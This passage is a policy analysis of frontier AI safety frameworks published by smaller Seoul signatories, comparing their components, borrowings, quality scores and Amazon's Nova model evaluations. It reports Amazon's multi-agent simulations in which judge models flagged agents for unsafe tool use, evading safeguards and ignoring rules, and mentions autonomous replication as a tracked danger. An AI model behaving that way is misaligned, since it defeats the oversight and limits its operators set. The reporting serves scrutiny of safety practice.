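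NVIDIA's document applies the company's general method for assessing AI products to frontier models. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that "exceeds" the most advanced existing models, whereas the Seoul text also covers models that match them.

The method has two stages. NVIDIA first rates a product from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and takes the highest of the three ratings. A frontier model is MR5, so it needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. NVIDIA gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. NVIDIA can lower the rating to MR4 by testing the model under narrow conditions and using technical controls to restrict it to them. The leader of the business unit can then approve the model instead of the committee.

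In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, so the total ranges from 1 to 64. A harm scores higher if it is common, permanent, sudden, hard to detect and random.

The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would harm. It also multiplies everything by frequency, so a hazard with a very low probability can score at most 16, even if it would kill millions. The formula may work for comparing faults in ordinary products, but it is poorly suited to the rare and extreme events that the Seoul commitments concern.

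NVIDIA illustrates the method with a model that can spread disinformation, whose score falls from 49 to 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds hidden watermarks. The published values cannot produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so this seems to be a sample layout rather than a real assessment. NVIDIA lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as possible hazards of frontier models, but sets no score at which it would have to withhold a model.

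### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, found that under published frameworks, companies typically assess whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. For example, a company might find in a controlled trial before release that people with only introductory biology get much further in planning a biological weapon with its general-purpose chatbot than with a search engine, although many of their plans would still fail.

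The result would probably cross G42's threshold, which mentions detailed advice to someone with introductory biology. G42 would have to raise its deployment and security safeguards under the oversight of its Governance Board, and halt if it could not make them adequate. Publishing the weights would be hard to justify, because G42 associates open release with level 1. The level descriptions leave some doubt about which level applies to this chatbot. Security level 2 is for models that need controlled access, while level 3 is for models approaching abilities that could assist state weapons programmes, and a model can be very useful to beginners without being useful to a state.

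Amazon could reach a different answer from the same trial because its threshold requires that novices be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The chatbot gives novices material help, but many of the plans in the trial would fail. Amazon does not say what success rate counts as reliable.

If Amazon decided the chatbot had crossed the threshold, the testing team would report to the three recipients. Amazon would add safeguards, test them and hold back the public release until senior leadership approved. It could keep training the model and using it internally. If Amazon decided the chatbot was just below the threshold, the framework would require no additional safeguards, although Amazon should still publish information about the evaluation at launch.

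Under Naver's 2024 version, a general-purpose chatbot with this ability would have a high need for guardrails. Naver would withhold it until protections had reduced the risk enough, and the board would make the final decision. But the framework did not require a trial like the one in this example or specify how Naver would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The 2026 version commits Naver to less in this case. The danger counts as a risk to the public's life and physical safety, but the chatbot might not fall in a high-impact area under Korean law. As a widely used general service, it would need safety measures before launch, and Naver would then determine whether it met the company's safety standards. Naver does not state those standards in the framework or commit to cancelling the launch if the service fails them. It is unclear whether any duty would apply if Naver had not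 yet put the model into a service.

Cohere's framework would not require anyone to run the trial. If a red-teamer discovered the problem anyway, Cohere could treat it as malicious use, add filters and train the model to refuse. The Chief Scientist could also hold the model back under the general duty to decide whether a product is safe, but would not have to. The model could still pass the test of no significant regressions. In a private installation, the customer would be responsible for spotting an employee who misused the model.

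### Promises an outsider could check

Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if keeping it produces public evidence. Amazon's report to its senior leadership, the Chief Scientist's decision at Cohere and NVIDIA's committee approval normally produce none. Keeping the following promises should produce at least some evidence, although in a few cases the company would have to choose to release it.

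| Company | Promise | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Publish information on safety evaluations when launching a frontier model | A model card or report that covers all three dangers |
| Amazon | Revisit the framework at least once a year | A new version, or a statement that Amazon reviewed the old one |
| G42 | Publish a transparency report every year | A new report each year that covers frontier models |
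| G42 | Have outsiders review its practices every year | The reviewer's name and findings |
| G42 | Set up governance within six months and expand red-teaming within twelve | Dated accounts of the board's work and of the tests |
| Naver (2024 version) | Evaluate frontier systems every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance | Dated evaluations, and a statement of which models qualified |
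| Naver (2026 version) | Report regularly on its AI safety work | Successive editions of its AI Safety Progress Report |
| Naver (2026 version) | Warn users when realistic AI-generated content could mislead or harm them | Notices in Naver's own services |
| Cohere | Publish its models' evaluation results and limitations | Documentation for each new model, including results on bias |
| Cohere | Have independent testers try to break in before major releases | A statement or summary from the testers |
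| Magic | Develop tests for its four dangers before deploying frontier coding models | Published tests or results that predate the release |
| NVIDIA | Store the relevant data from its risk evaluations in model cards | Named hazards and remaining risk in each card |

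## How much the smaller signatories took from the leading labs

Only three safety frameworks existed when the companies signed in Seoul, so every company that wrote one later had the same three examples. A company could copy their wording, use their concepts under new names, or include the same components, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting. Shared components are weak evidence of borrowing, because every signatory had committed to most of them in Seoul. A shared unusual concept or number is better evidence, since two companies are unlikely to arrive at it separately.

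G42 and Amazon borrowed the most from the leading labs. Naver and Magic share particular rules and terms with those labs, while Cohere and NVIDIA mostly developed their own approaches.

### The same components

In August 2024 METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and identified nine components that all three shared, from capability thresholds to a way of updating the framework.

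METR checked the nine later frameworks against this list in March 2025 and again in December. The table shows how many components METR found at each of the six smaller signatories.

| Company | March 2025 | December 2025 | Still missing in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | Halting deployment; full abilities |
| Naver (2024 version) | 5 | 5 | Thresholds; security for weights; halting development; full abilities |
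| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | Thresholds; halting deployment; full abilities; timetable |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Thresholds; both halting conditions; full abilities; timetable |

The nine components were chosen so that the first three frameworks have all of them, so the count measures how closely a framework resembles those three and is a weak measure of its quality. In December, the smaller signatories had 38 of a possible 54 components between them. Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which also had no framework before Seoul, had 24 of 27.

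The components that all six companies have are easy to write about in general terms, while the ones most often missing could force a company to stop work or to learn something unwelcome about its model.

METR changed three of the 54 entries between March and December. It newly credited Cohere with safeguards for released models, although Cohere is not known to have revised its document. It also newly credited NVIDIA with accountability and conditions for halting development. NVIDIA may have revised its text in August 2025, or METR may have read the same passages more generously. A difference of one component between two companies therefore means little.

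### The same concepts under new names

The closest counterparts are easier to judge side by side.

| Company | Its term or rule | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Threshold" | Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" |
| G42 | Four levels each of deployment and security safeguards | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, with deployment and security standards |
| Naver (2024 version) | Evaluate every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Google DeepMind's aim to evaluate at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
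| Magic | "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a danger | The same term in OpenAI's framework |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence, CBRN, and persuasion and manipulation as hazards | Cybersecurity, CBRN and persuasion in OpenAI's first framework |
| Cohere | Comparison with the previous model | None close |

Naver's rule is the clearest case. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, set an interval based on the numbers six and three. Naver's framework, dated one month later, used both numbers. Naver (2024) also suggested computing power as the indicator of performance, which makes its rule even more similar to Google DeepMind's. The Seoul text contains neither number, so Naver very probably took them from Google DeepMind, directly or through someone who had read its framework.

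Naver changed Google DeepMind's rule when copying it. Google DeepMind tied the three months to progress in fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, while Naver made them a calendar interval for frontier systems in general. Naver also replaced effective compute, which adjusts raw computing power for better methods, with "performance", which it did not define.

Amazon's term is nearly identical to Google DeepMind's and serves nearly the same function. Google DeepMind's first version (2024) describes critical levels as those at which models "may pose severe risks", and Amazon describes its thresholds as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". Both companies promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches that point. If Amazon borrowed the term, the 2024 version is the more likely source, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*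 (2025) is dated 4 February, five days before the date in Amazon's file name.

Amazon left out the security scale that gives Google DeepMind's term its meaning. In version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability: level 2 for a model that helps with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work. Amazon has one threshold per danger and does not tie it to a stated security standard.

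Amazon also set a higher threshold for automated AI research than two of the leading labs did. In the 2025 versions of their policies that METR quotes, a model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and OpenAI's "High" level when it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Amazon's threshold requires full automation, so Amazon would take no extra measures at the stages where OpenAI and Anthropic promise to add safeguards.

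G42's levels resemble Anthropic's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic used the name "AI Safety Levels" for the safeguards required at each level of ability. Anthropic later split each level into a deployment standard and a security standard, and G42 has a separate set of levels for each. G42 reserves its third security level for models that could "uplift state programs". Anthropic's higher CBRN threshold similarly covers models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

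G42 took the outline but much less of the detail. Anthropic lists four criteria for its third security level and seven for deployment, one of which requires it to show that it would find and fix successful attacks quickly. G42 gives a goal for each level and examples of measures. Google DeepMind also separates deployment from security, so G42 may have drawn on both companies.

Magic and OpenAI overlap mostly in vocabulary. Researchers already used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for models that can copy themselves and acquire resources, so Magic could have adopted the term without taking it from OpenAI. NVIDIA's hazards match three of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework, but NVIDIA lists large-scale discrimination instead of model autonomy. NVIDIA also assesses its hazards with a product-safety method that OpenAI's framework doesn't use.

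### Copied wording

No published study appears to measure how much text the frameworks share. A useful study would compare dated versions of every framework with each other and with the Seoul text, and would discount stock phrases such as "severe risk". Similar structure isn't enough to show shared text, since two companies can follow the same outline and write every sentence themselves.

The results would be hard to interpret, as one phrase shows. Magic's threshold for AI research includes a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Anthropic's higher threshold is a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The similarity is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't establish that Magic copied Anthropic. Magic wrote its policy in 2024, while METR quotes Anthropic's phrase from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic may have used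 the phrase earlier, it may have taken the phrase from Magic, or both may have found it in a third text.

### Where the likeness could have come from

The simplest explanation for the shared components is the Seoul text, which covers eight of the nine components on METR's list. A company could have matched most of the list by answering the commitments paragraph by paragraph, without reading another company's framework. But the governments had drawn on the three existing policies, so a company that followed the Seoul text was still adopting the labs' ideas indirectly.

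The ninth component, drawing out a model's full abilities, has no clear counterpart in the Seoul text. It means testing a model with good prompts, tools and extra training, so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look safe. Among the smaller signatories, only Amazon and G42 promise this, and only they acknowledge METR's help. METR specialises in such tests, so its advice is a plausible source of the idea. But two companies are too few to be sure, and both could have found it in any of the first three frameworks.

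Companies that seek out an adviser like METR may already have wanted a fuller framework, so the advice may not have caused the result. METR is also in an awkward position because it proposed this kind of policy, advised two of the companies and drew up the list on which those two do best.

METR's August 2024 comparison could have influenced companies that METR never advised. It was published six months before the Paris summit and set out the nine components with excerpts from each of the first three frameworks, so anyone writing a framework that winter could have used it as a checklist.

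METR's templates came too late to play the same part. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a fill-in policy for a hypothetical developer, and METR has given up its copyright so that anyone may reuse the text. An earlier edition with the same title follows the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in March 2025. All six smaller signatories had published by the end of that month.

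The templates show what a company could copy now. Under the November 2025 edition, a developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must set at least one tier beyond what its models can already do. It must also fully reassess its most capable released model at least every six months, with some exceptions. In METR's sample cyber tier from August 2025, a model reaches the tier if it can succeed half the time on attack problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that the template is not state of the art and that copying it would not be enough to make the risks acceptable.

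Amazon cites a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, for its split between "maximal capability evaluations" and a "safeguards evaluation", and for its account of uplift studies. Some of the apparent copying between companies is therefore vocabulary that the industry developed together. Similarly, Magic's planned security measures follow a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights, and Google DeepMind's security levels follow RAND's scheme.

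The Frontier Model Forum described the published thresholds for biological weapons as mostly "slight variations on the same core" idea, and those of Amazon, G42 and Magic fit this description. Companies could independently decide to focus on help for non-experts, since few people have the expertise to make such a weapon.

Direct borrowing from a leading lab best explains Naver's evaluation interval and probably the name of Amazon's thresholds. The Seoul text, shared advisers or industry vocabulary would explain most of the other similarities just as well.

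### Where they departed

Cohere made the most deliberate break. Its framework discusses other companies' thresholds before rejecting them, so Cohere knew what it was declining to copy.

NVIDIA started from its existing method for judging products. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first assess what a model can do, then set safeguards. NVIDIA also considers how customers will use a product, which suits a company that mostly supplies other developers.

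Magic kept the leading labs' categories of danger but used a coding benchmark to trigger its full tests. METR notes that only Magic and xAI rely so heavily on numerical benchmarks. The benchmark trigger makes Magic's policy easier to check than most, because an outsider who knows the score can tell whether the tests are due.

Amazon's departures are smaller and unexplained. Besides conditions for halting development, Amazon left out one of the more useful details it could have copied, a fixed baseline for judging how much a model helps attackers. In the version of its policy that METR quoted in March 2025, Anthropic compared attackers who had its model with attackers who had "2023-level online resources". OpenAI later used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date would have kept Amazon's threshold from rising as its rivals' models improved.

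G42 covers fewer dangers than the leading labs, but it promises to develop safeguards for biological design tools, which are specialised AI models for designing biological molecules. The leading labs barely mention these tools in the passages METR quotes. Most frameworks concern general-purpose models, and a company could build a dangerous design tool without crossing any threshold set for those models.

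Naver moved furthest from the leading labs, but not until 2026, when it rewrote its framework around services and dropped the interval it had shared with Google DeepMind. The new framework has little in common with METR's public template, which was available by then.

### How the documents score

Likeness to the leading labs is not the same as quality. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tested quality separately in their study of December 2025, using criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas:

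- **Identification:** finding known and unknown risks, and working out how they could cause harm
- **Analysis:** setting acceptable levels of risk, and measures that show when a model is near them
- **Treatment:** safeguards, security and checks on whether they work
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object, and who checks the company

Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 10% means that a company barely mentions the subject, 50% that it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100% that nothing is missing. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the results for consistency.

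| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver (2024 version) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
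| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |

The six smaller signatories have a median score of 13.5%, compared with 20.5% for the six prominent ones. But the groups overlap. G42 scored above Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Amazon tied with Microsoft at 18%, and NVIDIA tied with xAI at 16%.

G42's result needs some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but an adviser is likely to recommend the same things it looks for when scoring. The median for the other five smaller signatories is 11%.

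Companies with more of METR's nine components mostly scored higher, with one clear exception. Magic has seven components and scored 11%, while NVIDIA has five and scored 16%. Magic covers the expected subjects briefly, while NVIDIA leaves several out but describes everyday risk management in more detail. NVIDIA scored highest of all twelve companies for risk culture, and it promises regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers to catch early signs of danger.

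Other smaller signatories also led on particular points. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, which consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. No other company scored above 25% on this point. G42 also led on outside audits with 90%, because it promised a yearly check of compliance with the whole framework. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews that cover only whether it followed its procedures. Naver scored 90% for its rule that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, the same score as OpenAI, while Anthropic scored 25%.

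Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score, under the usual weights, if it copied the best published provision for every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median of 18% for all twelve companies. Such a company would take its audits from G42, for example, its risk culture from NVIDIA and its safety officer from Anthropic. It would score highest in governance, at 75%, and lowest in analysis, at 39%. Companies can adopt boards, audits and committees from older industries, but nobody has yet written a good way to define acceptable risk from an AI model.

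By this measure, the smaller signatories borrowed too little. Every one of them could have published a much stronger document without inventing anything. The leading labs could have borrowed too, since the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of those scores may be high because companies with less capable models feel less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to make.

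The study has other limits. It scores whether a provision exists, so a threshold can earn points even if it is far too high. It leaves out model cards and internal practice, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly. Some low scores may also reflect how young the field is, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices behind the criteria. The scores are now partly out of date. The revised study mentions Anthropic's February 2026 policy but still scores the previous one, and Naver's 10% is for its 2024 framework.

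### The leading labs loosen their pledges to pause

The documents that the smaller signatories could copy have changed since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. However, readers can confirm the changes in the companies' own texts without relying on the reviewers' judgment.

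Anthropic made the clearest change. Version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now starts with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. A separate appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors.

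Google DeepMind loosened its *Frontier Safety Framework* in version 3.0, in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that this version lets the company justify a release by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose, a provision absent from version 2.0. Google DeepMind also replaced a numerical example of faster AI research, a doubling of the earlier pace, with the words "substantially accelerating". Version 3.1 adds a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness.

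OpenAI's first framework barred further development of any model whose risk stayed above "high" after safeguards. The second version, as METR quotes it, requires a model at the "Critical" level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the risk that remains.

Meta's change is mixed. In its first framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. In the matching sentence of the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta replaced those words with a promise to apply a table of measures. But Meta also widened the threshold, which used to cover only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and now covers one that would "substantially contribute" to it.

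There is a reasonable case for conditional pledges, because if one company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer and the company that cared most about the danger loses its influence. But such pledges also mean that when one company lowers its standard, the others have a reason to lower theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint pause, though neither has committed to stopping first. The Future of Life Institute notes that a joint pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms that each could verify.

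A clause like this would constrain a smaller signatory even less. Its models usually trail the frontier, so it could nearly always argue that a release adds little to the risk from models already on the market. If G42 or Amazon copied Google DeepMind's new provision, that company's promise to halt might never apply.

There is no sign that Amazon or G42 has done so, though the evidence is thin. The latest evidence that they still use their original frameworks dates from January 2026 for Amazon and October 2025 for G42, before Anthropic's change, so it can't show how either company responded. METR's list showed no revision by Magic or NVIDIA as of December 2025. Cohere had no halting conditions to weaken.

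Naver is the only smaller signatory known to have rewritten its framework after the leading labs began to retreat, and the new version lacks the old one's bars on release. But Naver's reasons differed from Anthropic's. Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, linked the new version to Naver's strategy of building AI into its existing services and to South Korea's new AI law.

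## What the publishing companies did afterwards

A company can publish a safety framework without changing how it works. Organisation theorists call this gap between formal policy and practice decoupling. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. Enforcing them strictly could disrupt the work, so organisations let practice differ from policy and rely on good faith instead of inspection.

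Decoupling does not require deceit. The people who write a framework can sincerely mean it while the engineers who train the models work as they did before. The rush before the Paris summit, when six companies published frameworks in eight days, is consistent with decoupling, but also with companies working to a deadline and fully intending to follow their frameworks. Only their later conduct can show which explanation is right.

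A company followed through if, for each model it has released since February 2025, it reported the evaluations, decisions and audits that its framework promises. Reports of embarrassing results, or of product changes made because of them, are better evidence than other reports, because a company that wanted only to appear safe would have little reason to publish such results or act on them.

### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

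Amazon published its first evaluation in July 2025, five months after its framework. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's most capable model at the time for all three dangers in the framework: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They were on Amazon's responsible AI team. Two outside organisations reviewed parts of the work: Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons and METR for AI research. Amazon's security teams did the human testing for cyberattacks, which no outsider reviewed.

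Amazon began its weapons evaluations with automated benchmarks. Nova Premier did only slightly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, but much better at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Nemesys then selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts graded each of Nova Premier's answers without seeing each other's grades. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as requests that the model should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that experts had marked about 72 of the 120 prompts this way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed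 an ability that is necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's threshold on biological weapons.

Amazon could have left this result out, and publishing it is some evidence that the framework was not only for show. But the testing was narrower than the framework suggests. Nemesys graded answers without the comparison group that an uplift study needs. Its prompts were all about biology, so the only tests Krishna and colleagues describe for radiological and nuclear weapons are benchmark questions on radiochemical separations.

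Amazon tested Nova Premier's cyberattack abilities with sets of questions on security knowledge and 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed program to recover hidden text. Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the questions but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's security teams also tried to use the model to write malware that evades detection and to find already-fixed flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that its guardrails held.

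These tests probably understate what the model can do. In one challenge, Nova Premier planned an attack correctly, but a content filter stopped it before it could write the working code. In others, the model failed to finish an attack, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to its safety training rather than a lack of skill. If they are right, the flat score on the challenges is weak evidence that the model's ability is limited. Amazon had promised a "maximal capability evaluation", which should establish what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but a test with the filters running measures the model and its safeguards together.

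METR raised the same problem with the tests of AI research. Amazon ran Nova Premier on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, which was to repair a damaged language model, Nova Premier worked out the model's structure from a series of error messages but then submitted a file that would not run. METR re-scored six tasks by hand and found that every solution either failed or fell well short of the reference solutions. It saw no sign that refusals had hidden the model's abilities. However, filters had been active during a second set of trials, which simulated several copies of the model working together or competing, and METR recommended repeating some of these trials with the safeguards off.

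Across 100 rounds of those simulations, other AI models acting as judges flagged the behaviour of 32.2% of the agents running on Nova Premier, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro. The judges looked for unsafe use of tools, evasion of safeguards and disregard for the rules of the simulation. Amazon attributes the higher rate to more capable models behaving in more complex ways, which gives the judges more to flag. It reviewed the flagged cases and decided that none crossed a threshold.

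Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release and said the external reviewers agreed, which goes further than the reviewers' findings. METR judged only automated AI research, and Nemesys based its conclusion on what Amazon calls a "limited exploratory analysis" of biology. Amazon did not say what score would have crossed a threshold, so readers cannot tell how close the model came. The report does not describe the senior leadership review that the framework requires.

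### A larger trial for Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon later evaluated a second model, which matters because a single report could have been a gesture made soon after the summit. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for the same three dangers and compares the three models' results on the weapons benchmarks.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
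|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting errors in lab procedures, short questions | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Correcting errors in lab procedures, long answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The last row shows scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. Both newer models beat the 22.1% average of expert virologists with internet access. Amazon did not include this test in its July 2025 report, so readers learned only in January 2026 that Nova Premier had outscored the experts. A high score weakens any argument that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but it does not show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help, since troubleshooting is one step among many.

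Nemesys also ran another, much larger study, with nearly 800 participants, covering all four kinds of weapon. The study found that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall CBRN threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring for related topics.

This is the best evidence that Amazon's framework affects what the company does. Amazon changed the product after an outside evaluator found a problem, although the framework did not require a change for a model below the threshold. The finding also shows the value of the wider study, since the biology prompts that Nemesys had used on Nova Premier could not have revealed a radiological risk.

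However, Amazon did not publish the size of the radiological uplift, the number of participants with and without the model, or any test of whether the new filters worked. Readers therefore cannot check Amazon's conclusion that a meaningful increase in one category still left the model below the threshold overall.

The cyber tests were also more demanding this time. Amazon connected Nova 2.0 Lite to Hack The Box, a service with realistic networks for practising attacks, including private challenges with no published solutions. The model first worked alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally with a human's help. Amazon found a marginal improvement in cloud security testing and no material help in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities. On the capture-the-flag challenges, the model beat Nova Pro by 7.5%, mostly on the easier ones. Again, Amazon names no outside reviewer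 for this danger. Its report also describes the cyber threshold once as help for a "non-expert" and once as help for "moderately skilled actors". The framework uses the second, which a model would reach sooner.

On AI research, Nova 2.0 Lite failed at an earlier stage of the task of repairing a damaged model than Nova Premier had. METR again concluded that the model was below the threshold. It reviewed Amazon's reasoning, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, and did not run its own tests. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that weak testing had badly underestimated the model, which partly answers METR's earlier concern. The report mentions simulations with several agents but gives no results, so it is unclear whether the flagged behaviour became more or less common.

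AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) dates the release of Nova 2.0 Lite to 2 December 2025, and the safety report with the full results followed in January. The evaluation probably preceded the release, because METR discussed how long Amazon would use the model internally before releasing it. A short statement in the model card on launch day would have met Amazon's promise to publish information at launch. The detailed report, which outsiders need to judge Amazon's decision to release the model, came too late for anyone deciding in December whether to use it.

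### From Nova to Ergo

Amazon promised in January 2026 to publish safety reports for later Nova models as they became generally available. That promise does not cover models in preview. AWS opened a preview of Nova 2 Pro, which it called its "most intelligent model", on the day it released Nova 2 Lite. The January report covers Lite and, by extension, Nova Act, an agent that runs on a custom version of Lite, but it does not cover Pro. Customers can use a model while it is in preview, so a company that reports only on general releases can leave its strongest model unreported for as long as the preview lasts.

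In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova line, including Nova Premier, to concentrate on one new frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's promise to report on future Nova models therefore has little left to cover, but its framework still applies because Amazon wrote it for frontier models under any name.

Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as a "frontier open-weights model" for software engineering and other long tasks. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On Amazon's internal software test, it scored 65.4, well behind Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8. Amazon would find it hard to argue that a model it markets as "frontier" falls outside its framework.

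Ergo is a harder case for the framework than Nova was. Amazon defended releasing Nova 2.0 Lite partly by citing filters and continuous monitoring, and it used the same tools against the radiological risk. Neither protects a model that people download and run on their own hardware. Amazon also advertises that customers can customise Ergo with their own data, and this kind of retraining can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The safeguards evaluation for Ergo would have to show that the model is safe without filters and after hostile retraining, or that its abilities without safeguards are below every threshold.

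That evidence should appear in Ergo's model card and any later safety report. The full report on Nova 2.0 Lite came out a month or more after the model launched, so a detailed evaluation of Ergo might not come out until early 2027. A delay matters more for an open-weight model because Amazon cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

### The other five publishers

It is less clear whether G42, Naver, Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA kept their promises, partly because several of them did not specify clearly when a duty applies.

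G42 published a transparency report in October 2025, which meets its promise to report yearly, at least in form. A published external review would be more informative than another company report, especially if it described a decision by the Frontier AI Governance Board. G42's deadlines for governance and wider red-teaming have both passed, so it should now be able to describe finished work in both areas.

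Naver's three-month evaluation cycle was in effect from June 2024 until July 2026, long enough for eight rounds of tests. These would most naturally appear in the technical reports on HyperCLOVA X, Naver's main language model. But a report without severe-risk tests would not prove a breach, because the cycle may never have applied to that model. To settle the question, Naver would have to say which of its models, if any, it had treated as frontier AI.

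Evidence of whether Cohere followed through would be in the documentation for its Command models. Cohere could release a Command model without testing it for weapons risks and still comply with its own framework, though perhaps not with paragraph I of the Seoul commitments.

Magic promised to develop tests for the four dangers in its policy before releasing frontier coding models. If Magic has not released such a model, the promise is not yet due. A start-up that never releases one could keep its policy on its website for years without either following or breaking it.

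NVIDIA does release models, including the open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. In Amazon's comparison of December 2026, Nemotron scored 3.7 on DeepSWE and zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work on which the best models score above 60. Amazon was testing a rival's product and favoured coding tasks. Nemotron came much closer to the leaders on a test of professional work, but it still falls far short of NVIDIA's own definition of frontier AI. NVIDIA could therefore release it without applying the strictest part of its procedure, but could still publish the results of its ordinary risk assessment in the model card, as it promised.

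### Which promises have public evidence

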